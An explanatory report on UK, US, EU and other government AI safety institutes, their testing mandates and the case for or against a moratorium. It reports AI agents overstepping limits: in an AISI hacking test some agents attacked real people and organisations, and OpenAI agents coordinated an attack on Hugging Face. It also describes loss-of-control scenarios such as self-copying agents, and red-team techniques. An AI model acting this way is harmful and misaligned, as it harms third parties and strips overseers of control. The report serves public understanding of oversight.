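# Government AI safety institutes and the case against an AI moratorium

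## Background: AI safety institutes, catastrophic risk and calls for a pause

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier AI, and research the dangers they pose. Britain launched the first institute in November 2023, and the United States set up its own at about the same time. Most governments with such institutes accept that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, yet they have let its development continue. Critics, including prominent AI scientists, want governments to stop some or all of this development until someone can show that it is safe.

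The UK government announced its AI Safety Institute in a press release of 2 November 2023, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute would test new AI systems before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to "the most unlikely but extreme risk", humanity losing control of AI completely. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has more than 100 technical staff. Their basic tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of these tests, found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months.

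The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), the center would keep evaluating the safety and vulnerabilities of AI systems while paying more attention to the potential of commercial AI.

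### How developers make a frontier model, and where a government could step in

A developer starts with a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the network predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real fragment and adjusts the weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. Repeating this over a vast body of text and code takes a data centre full of specialised chips weeks or months. Developers don't write the resulting abilities in by hand, so nobody fully knows what a model can do until someone tests it.

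The developer then fine-tunes the same network, training it further on chosen examples and on feedback about its answers, so that it follows instructions, uses software tools and refuses dangerous requests. After fine-tuning, the developer releases the model. If the model is closed, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, which it can later withdraw. Releasing an open-weight model means publishing the weights, and nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded.

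A government could intervene at any of these points, with different effects:

- Before training there is no model to test, but a government can refuse permission for the run or restrict the chips. That is the only point at which a halt keeps the new abilities from existing at all.
- During training, testers can examine saved intermediate copies, and a government with the legal power could order the run to stop.
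- After fine-tuning, testers can examine the model in nearly its final form. Evaluation at this point is called pre-deployment testing, and it leaves time to strengthen safeguards or block the release.
- After release, testing can still find problems. The remedy is then to withdraw or repair a closed model, and for an open-weight model there may be no remedy.

Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, to help with their own AI research, as participants noted in *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A test just before release comes too late for anything that goes wrong during this internal use. Staff at the AI Security Institute now treat this as a pressing problem. Their *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks are emerging earlier, during development itself,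 and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. It adds that they are not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

### Four terms for the danger

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the collapse of essential services. For example, someone could use an AI system to help design a virus that causes a pandemic.

Existential risk is narrower than catastrophic risk. It is the chance of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe but not an existential one, because the survivors could rebuild. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a September 2026 paper from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, describes a scenario in which superintelligent systems irreversibly escape human control and "act to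 marginalize humanity". This would qualify as existential even if people survived, because they could permanently lose the ability to make important decisions.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Suppose an AI agent, a model that takes actions on computers by itself, copied itself to rented servers in a dozen countries, and its developer could not reach them all. The harm would depend on how capable the agent was, and could range from an expensive nuisance to an existential threat.

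Superintelligence is AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A single system that did better than the best virologists, chip designers, generals and negotiators at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, when he defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

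In the United States the word now also has a political use. President Trump's administration has campaigned since September 2026 to rename AI in general "super intelligence", or SI. The Homeland Security Secretary corrected a reporter on the point during a briefing about a nationwide grounding of flights (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*). Some experts call the phrase more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). As a result of the campaign, CAISI's official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is also the title of its NIST page. The "commercial SI systems" that it helps to test are ordinary commercial AI, and the renaming is not evidence that any of them is superintelligent in the technical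 sense.

### Misuse, and harm from the system's own behaviour

Misuse occurs when a person uses an AI system to help them do harm. For example, a criminal might have it write code for a cyberattack, or a terrorist group might have it solve a problem in growing a pathogen. An AI system can also do something harmful that neither its developer nor its user asked for.

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* of 4 August 2026 describes an incident during the institute's own tests of whether models could be misused for cyberattacks. To see the models' full abilities, staff gave them access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. They ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs (about 8%) an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The security team noticed unusual data transfers on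 28 July and contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it.

People did stop the agents, so this was not a full loss of control. The 8% comes from a single challenge under deliberately permissive conditions, so it is not a rate for AI products in everyday use. But the incident shows that the behaviour can occur in practice. That same month, agents inside OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that these agents had been communicating and collaborating beforehand.

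Misuse by people and harmful behavior that nobody asked for require different remedies and tests at different times. A filter that refuses requests for weapon designs will reduce misuse, but it does little about an agent that does harm without being asked. Most people can misuse a model only once it is released, so a test shortly before release can still catch that danger in time. The same test may be too late for a system that misbehaves by itself, because the company is already running it internally before release. Some cases fall in between, such as when a user gives a powerful agent a reckless instruction and does not watch what it does.

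### AI research done by AI

AI companies increasingly use their own systems to write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 calls this AI R&D automation. It could create a feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, which produces more capable AI. If the whole process ran without human intervention, it would be recursive self-improvement. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and AISI's staff are uncertain how far and how fast the automation will go. They are concerned that dangerous abilities, for example in hacking or biology, could arrive faster than anyone can measure them and develop safeguards.

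Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how much research effort AI adds and how much harder each new improvement is to find. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one doubling of capability takes a company 12 months and the next needs twice as much work. If AI has tripled the effective workforce by then, the next doubling takes 8 months, and progress accelerates. If AI has increased the workforce by only half, it takes 16 months, and progress slows despite AI's help.

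GovAI's paper makes the case that automating AI research could speed up progress far more than other factors slow it down. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and because AI systems can run as many parallel copies, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. This could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress happen in months or less. The paper also cites figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which reported in August 2026 that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

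A share of the work is different from a speed-up. If 26% of the working hours disappeared and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 35% faster. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the speed-up in a report that Anthropic commissioned. According to Salvaggio, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in the past year as they would previously have risen in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding, "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its estimate.

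None of this amounts to recursive self-improvement yet. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that "we are not there yet" and that the outcome is not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The experts at CSET's July 2025 workshop disagreed on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or to plateau. They also doubted that more data would settle the matter, since each camp interprets the data through its own assumptions about how AI research works. If they are right, an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

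### What a halt could mean

People who argue about "pausing AI" often have different policies in mind.

| Term | Who decides | What happens to development | When it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pause | The developers | They stop some of it | On a set date, or when they choose |
| Moratorium | Governments | Developers must stop whatever the order covers | Once stated conditions hold |
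| Permanent ban | Governments | Developers must stop whatever the ban covers | Never, unless governments repeal it |
| Pacing | Developers or governments, under agreed rules | It continues more slowly | When the parties change the rules |

A government can also order a pause, which is temporary by design, while a moratorium lasts until its conditions are met, which could take decades. The best-known appeals differ in this way. The signatories of the March 2023 open letter wanted a six-month pause, while those of the October 2025 statement on superintelligence wanted a prohibition until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Proposals also vary in scope. A moratorium on superintelligence would leave existing chatbots alone, whereas a halt to all large training runs would also freeze the next generation of ordinary products. Pacing can take the form of a speed limit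 on the growth of capabilities. GovAI's suggestions to policymakers include such a limit, as well as international agreements to slow progress if needed.

Any of these policies can apply in one country or in all of them. A single government can halt the work of companies within its reach without asking anyone else, but developers elsewhere can carry on. A British halt would leave OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, free to continue in the United States. An American halt would stop the leading companies, and developers elsewhere could then catch up. Tests of hacking ability give a partial measure of how long that might take. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on these tests as frontier closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.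 If the Chinese developers kept up their pace, they would catch up in hacking ability about half a year after a lone American halt. This is a rough guide at best, since other fields may differ and developers who learn from American models might slow down once there were no new ones to learn from.

If every country with frontier developers halted and kept to the halt, no rival could overtake them. This would require an agreement and a way to verify compliance, because a government that suspects cheating and cannot check has much the same reason to resume as one that halted alone. A country that halted alone would have little trouble with verification, since it would be policing its own companies, but the objection that rivals would overtake it is strong. An agreement between the United States and China alone would fall between these two cases and would cover most of the frontier.

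### Timeline, March 2023 to November 2026

- **March 2023:** Signatories of an open letter ask AI developers for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.
- **1–2 November 2023:** Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments agree the Bletchley Declaration.
- **2 November 2023:** The British government launches AISI.
- **May 2024:** Governments meet for a second AI summit, in Seoul.
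- **February 2025:** Britain renames AISI the AI Security Institute.
- **3 June 2025:** The US Commerce Department announces CAISI as the new name of its AI Safety Institute, MeriTalk reports.
- **October 2025:** Signatories of a public statement call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.
- **July 2026:** OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, and AISI finds that agents in one of its own tests have targeted real people and organisations.
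- **September 2026:** The White House begins its campaign to rename AI "super intelligence".
- **12 October 2026:** AISI publishes its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need.
- **30 November 2026:** Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems, in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

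## Why governments created the institutes and what they may do

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (CP 960), a policy paper that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) presented to Parliament in November 2023, explains why British ministers wanted an institute. They accepted that developers were learning to build powerful AI faster than anyone was learning to make it safe. They concluded that the first step was to understand the systems better, and that the government would have to do much of that work itself. The same concern could also support an argument for strict rules or a halt.

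### Why the state does its own testing

In 2023 most evaluations of frontier models took place inside the companies that had built them. DSIT complained that these companies followed no common standard and that nobody outside could verify their results. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, later told a New York Times reporter, "Companies can’t be left to mark their own homework" (reprinted in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). Even an honest company that has spent heavily on a model has good reason to read a borderline result generously, and an outsider who sees only a published summary can't tell whether it did.

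DSIT also argued that only governments can run certain national security tests, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. For example, a chatbot asked how to make a nerve agent may write a protocol that looks competent, but judging it requires knowing which steps cause real attempts to fail, and much of that knowledge is secret. This is the hardest of the paper's arguments to answer. An independent auditing firm could check the companies' own safety tests about as well as a government could, but it would need a government's help to judge a chatbot's answers about nerve agents.

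Ministers also had regulation in mind. They said that they could not make effective policy for a technology they did not understand, and that AISI's findings would inform the rules they eventually wrote. This is a reasonable argument for understanding the technology before regulating it, but it sets no end date, and DSIT did not say how much understanding would be enough. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that three years later AISI still has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only legislation could change that.

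The government also had a commercial motive. DSIT expected safer AI to lead to wider use of AI in Britain, and it wanted the country to become a global hub for safety research. So ministers presented the institute as one of the things that would let AI development go ahead, not as a step towards stopping it.

### From a taskforce to a permanent institute

The Star traces AISI to a May 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak recalls them saying that AI was improving faster and faster, that this would greatly affect the state, jobs and security, and that the speed had surprised them too.

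The meeting can't fully explain why the institute was created, because Sunak and his technology secretary had announced the Frontier AI Taskforce, which grew into the institute, in April 2023, a month before the three men came to see him. The meeting may well have turned an existing project towards the larger dangers. The people whose products AISI tests were also among those who persuaded the government to take the subject seriously.

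The Taskforce started with £100 million. It researched safety, looked for new uses of AI in public services and worked on strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. In November 2023 the government turned the safety research into AISI and left the other work with policy officials in DSIT. The Taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, stayed on, and its researchers became the institute's first staff. Hogarth had invested early in Anthropic and sold his shares after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 The Star reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion.

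The institute's access to models also came from the Taskforce. Leading companies had promised the Taskforce priority access to their systems, and DSIT said it would ask them to extend that promise to AISI. The arrangement was voluntary from the beginning.

In July 2026 Andy Burnham's government broke up DSIT and distributed its work among other departments. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI, which had been a DSIT directorate, moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the public sector to use AI moved there too. The move brings AISI closer to the prime minister, but it also puts the testers in the same department as the officials whose job is to spread AI through the civil service. The 2023 design had partly separated these roles. It is too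 early to tell whether the change matters in practice.

### AISI's mandate

DSIT gave AISI the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid or unexpected advances in AI. Taken literally, that is a modest aim, because an institute could fully achieve it without preventing a disaster that everyone had foreseen. DSIT's procurement notice *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* still used the phrase in 2025. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It adds that its staff develop and test mitigations, which goes somewhat further than monitoring.

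The founding paper assigned the institute three functions:

- It evaluates advanced AI systems, for their dangerous abilities, the strength of their safeguards and their effects on society.
- It carries out and funds safety research, particularly where companies and universities are doing too little. One early topic was the tendency of evaluators to underestimate what a system can do.
- It passes information between companies, governments, researchers and the public, on a voluntary basis. Competition law and the protection of trade secrets can keep AI companies from sharing information with each other. If one company found a trick that defeated the safeguards of every chatbot, for example, AISI could act as a go-between and warn the rest.

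As part of the third function, AISI became the secretariat for an international scientific review of AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The review became the *International AI Safety Report*, which summarises existing research and does not recommend policies.

For the evaluations themselves, DSIT listed four priorities:

- Dual-use capabilities are abilities with legitimate uses that could also help an attacker. Testers measure how much a model would help with hacking, chemical or biological science, persuasion, large disinformation campaigns or obtaining weapons.
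- Societal impacts include biased outputs, discrimination, psychological harm, invasion of privacy and damage to democracy. DSIT expected to study some of these after release, using data on how people actually use the systems.
- System safety and security is about whether a model's safeguards withstand a determined attacker. AISI has a red team for this, a group that plays the attacker. The Star describes its members rephrasing a forbidden request in various ways and then using an algorithm to bombard a chatbot with thousands of automated prompts. They report what works to the developer, which tries to fix it.
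- Loss of control covers the abilities that would make a system hard to contain, such as deceiving its operators, copying itself or adapting when people try to intervene. DSIT added that testers might track how well AI systems can create more powerful ones, the process that could lead to recursive self-improvement.

AISI's mandate also has explicit limits. AISI is not a regulator, does not declare any system safe, and takes no responsibility for release decisions. DSIT specified that an evaluation is not a pass/fail test.

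The institutes have a good technical reason not to certify models as safe. If testers get a model to design a working cyberattack, they know it can, but if they fail, the model may be incapable of it or they may not have found the right prompt. DSIT acknowledged that evaluations might not reveal the full extent of a system's abilities or show that its safeguards work, so the tests could not justify a certificate. The reason for staying out of release decisions is political, because someone has to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and this design leaves that decision to the developer.

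AISI can therefore examine a model after fine-tuning and again after release, but only with the developer's consent, and it cannot block a training run or a launch. It is also unclear how much AISI knows about how models are developed. The Star reports that AISI's researchers receive no information about how companies train the leading models, whereas the AI Security Institute says that it has "privileged access to their development approaches". Both may be partly right, since access depends on agreements with individual companies and could vary between them.

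That consent can also depend on a third party. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI regained access after 17 days.

### Staff, money and models tested

The AI Security Institute had recruited just over 30 technical staff by May 2024. By July 2026 it had more than 100, according to DSIT (2026). Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year. That is high for the British civil service, but The Star reports that many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

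AISI receives £66 million per financial year, has priority access to publicly funded computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, and can draw on more than £15 million for research grants. In 2023 the government promised to maintain the institute's annual funding for the rest of the decade, provided that AISI could keep showing that it needed the money. In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million, nearly twice AISI's annual budget, to pay for testing, research and developing technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

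AISI's annual budget is about nine times that of its American counterpart, excluding the new money. AISI receives £66 million a year, or about $88 million at The Star's exchange rate, while the US center will receive roughly $10 million in 2026. Press coverage often compares the two institutes' funding, but the figures can cover different periods. The Star compares the US center's $10 million for one year with £360 million (about $480 million) of government backing for AISI, a ratio of 48 to one, but £360 million would cover more than five years at £66 million a year.

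AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025, according to its director's *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). DSIT gave the same figure in its annual report for the year to March 2026, so the current total is probably higher. The figure is a poor guide to how thorough the tests were, because a few days of testing a finished model count the same as several months of joint work with its developer.

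### What the 2025 renaming changed

Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced the new name in Munich on 14 February 2025. In the official text of the speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that the institute's scientists were "not looking into freedom of speech" and not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination. This narrowed the institute's work, since the evaluation priorities in 2023 had included both bias and systemic discrimination.

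Most of the rest of the list remained. Kyle said the scientists' subjects included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the possibility that AI could undermine human control. Parts of the work on society also remained, although the speech could leave the impression that they had gone. AISI still studies how AI could influence people's views and how society can become more resilient as AI spreads. In 2025 its researchers published a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants in *Science*, which Beaumont lists among the year's achievements.

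Kyle also added a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on problems including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. AISI would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation, to assess models' dual-use scientific abilities. Kyle instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open or closed, and said Britain would share the results with allies but not make them public.

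Accounts differ on whether these changes broadened or narrowed the mandate. *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, says the mandate was broadened to include AI-enabled cyber threats and other hostile uses. But DSIT's founding paper had already put cybercrime and weapons at the top of the evaluation priorities and stated that both safety and security were in scope. Beaumont's description of the new remit as "clearer" and "more focused" is more accurate. The main exception is the criminal misuse team, which works on abuse that is already happening, so the new name did not limit AISI to extreme risks.

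Kyle said in Munich that testing was "not a barrier to market access". Ten days later, in a written statement to both Houses, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), ministers repeated the government's argument that Britain could have the prosperity it wanted from AI only if it dealt with the risks.

### The American center

The US institute began with an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on the first day of his second term, but kept the institute. His Commerce Secretary turned it into CAISI that June.

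Axios found that the center had kept testing, although observers had expected it to move from AI safety to speeding AI up. Its staff published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and asked for public comment on how to deploy AI agents securely.

CAISI tests American models under agreements with their developers. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that these agreements let government evaluators test models before and after release. They also allow testing in classified environments, with help from specialists across the government through the TRAINS Taskforce.

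Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed. Safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still contain a great deal of knowledge about them, and an attacker who bypassed the refusals, or stole the weights and trained the refusals away, would have access to all of it. Testing a model without its safeguards shows how much damage they are preventing. To test how well the safeguards work, testers need the version that the public will use.

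By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models. A single model can go through several evaluations, so this total does not show that the Americans have done more than AISI, whose figure of 30 counts models.

Besides running tests, CAISI is the main US government contact for companies that want to collaborate on AI testing, research and best practices. It also works with outside organisations on methods. One example is DualChem, a benchmark intended to help government agencies judge the risks of using AI in chemistry. The data company Scale published it in October 2026 as the first benchmark from a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

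Its stated concerns are narrower than AISI's. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the testing agreements focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It does not list loss of control, which DSIT made a priority for AISI in 2023.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that gave other agencies a role in testing models. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, is to develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026). The results help determine which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before selected partners receive it. It bars using these provisions to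 create a compulsory licence or permit, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

The administration finalised the framework in August 2026 but had not released it by September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The scheme is voluntary, and outsiders who cannot read its terms have little way of judging what the companies agreed to.

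Because the executive branch created the center, it is also vulnerable if the executive branch changes its mind. One director, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, was reportedly pushed out after four days, before Chris Fall took over (Axios). In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence (carried by PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). These reports don't show that anyone has altered a test result, but a government that wants a second opinion on the companies has some interest in that opinion being independent of the government as well.

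### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office has direct oversight of frontier models, but the British institute does not, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes both as having it. The European Commission created the office in early 2024, and it is a regulator with a testing function. Its authority comes from the AI Act, which binds any company offering a model in the EU.

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those powerful enough to cause serious harm across the EU market. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect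 the model from theft.

The Commission enforces these duties through the AI Office, which can:

- demand documents and information from the developer
- evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access for that purpose, including to source code
- require the developer to comply with the Act, or to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed
- restrict the model's availability in the EU, or require the developer to withdraw or recall it

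A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion.

These powers are much stronger than those of AISI or CAISI, but they have gaps that matter for a halt. The Act does not require a licence for a training run, and it largely exempts research on a model before the model reaches the market. An order to withdraw a model applies only in the EU, so an American company could obey it and keep developing the model at home. Recalling an open-weight model also achieves little. The Commission could not begin enforcing the rules until 2 August 2026, and developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

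| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | A government decision, with no statute of its own | Executive action, beginning with a 2023 order | The AI Act, adopted in 2024 |
| Access to models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | The Office can require it |
| Powers over a dangerous model | It can warn the developer and the government | It can warn the developer and other agencies | It can order fixes, restrict or recall the model in the EU, and seek fines |
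| Stated risks | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, criminal misuse | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons | Systemic risks, including mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Funding | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | About $10 million in 2026 | Part of the European Commission's budget |

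### Institutes in Asia and Canada

Most other governments have chosen something closer to the British design, usually smaller and inside an existing organisation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, often set up with British help.

Japan opened its institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that already worked on cybersecurity. The institute publishes guidance on how to evaluate AI systems and test them with simulated attacks, but does not regulate the companies that use the guidance. Singapore gave the role of safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. Canada's institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. It is abbreviated CAISI, as the American center was until it became CAISSI in 2026.

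South Korea also launched its institute in November 2024, at a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications. It has a firmer legal basis than most because the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for it. However, the science ministry enforces the duties that the Act places on companies. India announced its institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other research bodies with a government hub, so it has no single large team like AISI's.

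China's closest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025. It brings together existing universities, laboratories and policy institutes and represents them abroad. The association has no regulatory power, but a separate agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China, requires developers of public chatbots to undergo security assessments and register their services. A foreign government that wanted to negotiate about frontier AI would find technical experts in the association but would have to look elsewhere for officials with legal authority.

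### The international network

Ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to work together on AI safety science, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. By December 2025 the network had changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Beaumont presents the new name as a commitment to rigorous, evidence-driven methods. The new name also drops the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year.

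The members' joint work has mostly focused on testing methods. Two institutes that investigate the same question about the same model can get different answers because they word the prompts differently, give the model different tools or grade its responses by different standards. Until they resolve these differences, one country has little reason to rely on another's results.

The institutes' joint tests began in November 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. A second exercise, in 2025, examined whether models' safeguards worked as well in other languages as in English. This matters to most of the members because developers do much of their safety training in English. A third, in July 2025, tested agents, covering leaks of sensitive information,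 fraud and cybersecurity. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because they may take dozens of steps and do something harmful on the way to an acceptable result, so testers have to examine the whole record of their actions.

Individual members have developed some of the common tools. AISI publishes the code of Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. Shared software makes it easier for one institute to repeat another's test exactly.

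The network has no authority over developers, and members may ignore each other's findings. It was founded without China, one of the two countries whose agreement a worldwide halt would most need.

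## How governments describe catastrophic and existential risk

The Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023 was the first joint statement by governments that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". China was not part of the international network when it began later. Official documents since the declaration have rarely disputed that the danger exists. They differ mainly in who asserts that it does and what the government says it will do about it.

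### British wording in the autumn of 2023

A week before the Bletchley summit, the British government published *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*, a discussion paper that divided the dangers into harms to society, misuse and loss of control. It described two ways in which people could lose control. People might hand more and more decisions to AI systems because anyone who refused would fall behind competitors, or future systems might act to reduce human control. The first could happen even if no system resisted people. If every bank let AI agents approve loans and move money, and no bank could go back without falling behind, people could lose control of the financial system through a series of choices that each looked sensible.

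The officials reported that many experts thought a loss of control very unlikely, while many were concerned that it was a real possibility and could be permanent and catastrophic, but did not say which view they believed.

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, went slightly further in a companion paper. It found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that a badly controlled future system could pose an existential threat, and added that many experts considered this very unlikely. The finding is weak because it is compatible with a chance of one in ten or one in a million, which would justify very different policies.

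On 26 October Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, quoted a statement by hundreds of AI experts that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He then said that he did not want to be alarmist and that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk yet. He also refused to rush into regulation, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not fully understand.

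The Bletchley Declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", but it states the danger as the governments' own view, whereas the British papers attribute it to experts. It names misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI systems doing things that nobody wanted. The breadth of "catastrophic" probably made agreement easier, because governments worried about a cyberattack on a power grid could sign alongside governments worried about the end of humanity. The signatories promised to identify shared risks, study them together and develop their own policies, which could differ from country to country.

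A day later, in the founding paper for AISI, DSIT stated as fact that people could misuse AI for disinformation, cyberattacks and chemical weapons, but on loss of control it went back to citing experts, writing that "some experts are concerned". Within about a week, the British government had cited many experts on both sides, then none, then some. These differences probably reflect the purpose of each document more than any change of mind. The declaration bound nobody to act, whereas the founding paper went to Parliament, where members could ask what the government would do about any danger it asserted.

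### Wording that leaves the response open

British ministers kept three habits of phrasing from these early documents. They attributed warnings about loss of control to experts, mentioned benefits whenever they mentioned risks, and promised to replace speculation with evidence. These habits let ministers acknowledge a very large danger without saying what would count as an adequate response, though none is dishonest and each has a decent justification.

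A minister can acknowledge a danger without estimating it by attributing the concern to experts. In December 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether the government had considered ways to reduce the risk from autonomous AI systems that evade human control. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) accepted that models could pose new risks by behaving in unintended ways. He said that many experts took seriously the possibility that this might lead to loss of control, and that it "warrants close attention". He pointed to AISI's tracking of the relevant abilities and to the Alignment Project, which distributes up to £15 million for research on making AI systems reliably follow human values.

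When scientists disagree, reporting their disagreement is more accurate than pretending to have settled it. Ministers also seem to stop attributing claims to experts once they have firmer evidence. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders in April 2026, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned that new models were becoming able to do hacking work that had previously needed rare expertise, and they cited no experts for this. They had good reason to be direct, because AISI had found that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. No model had done so before, according to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt.

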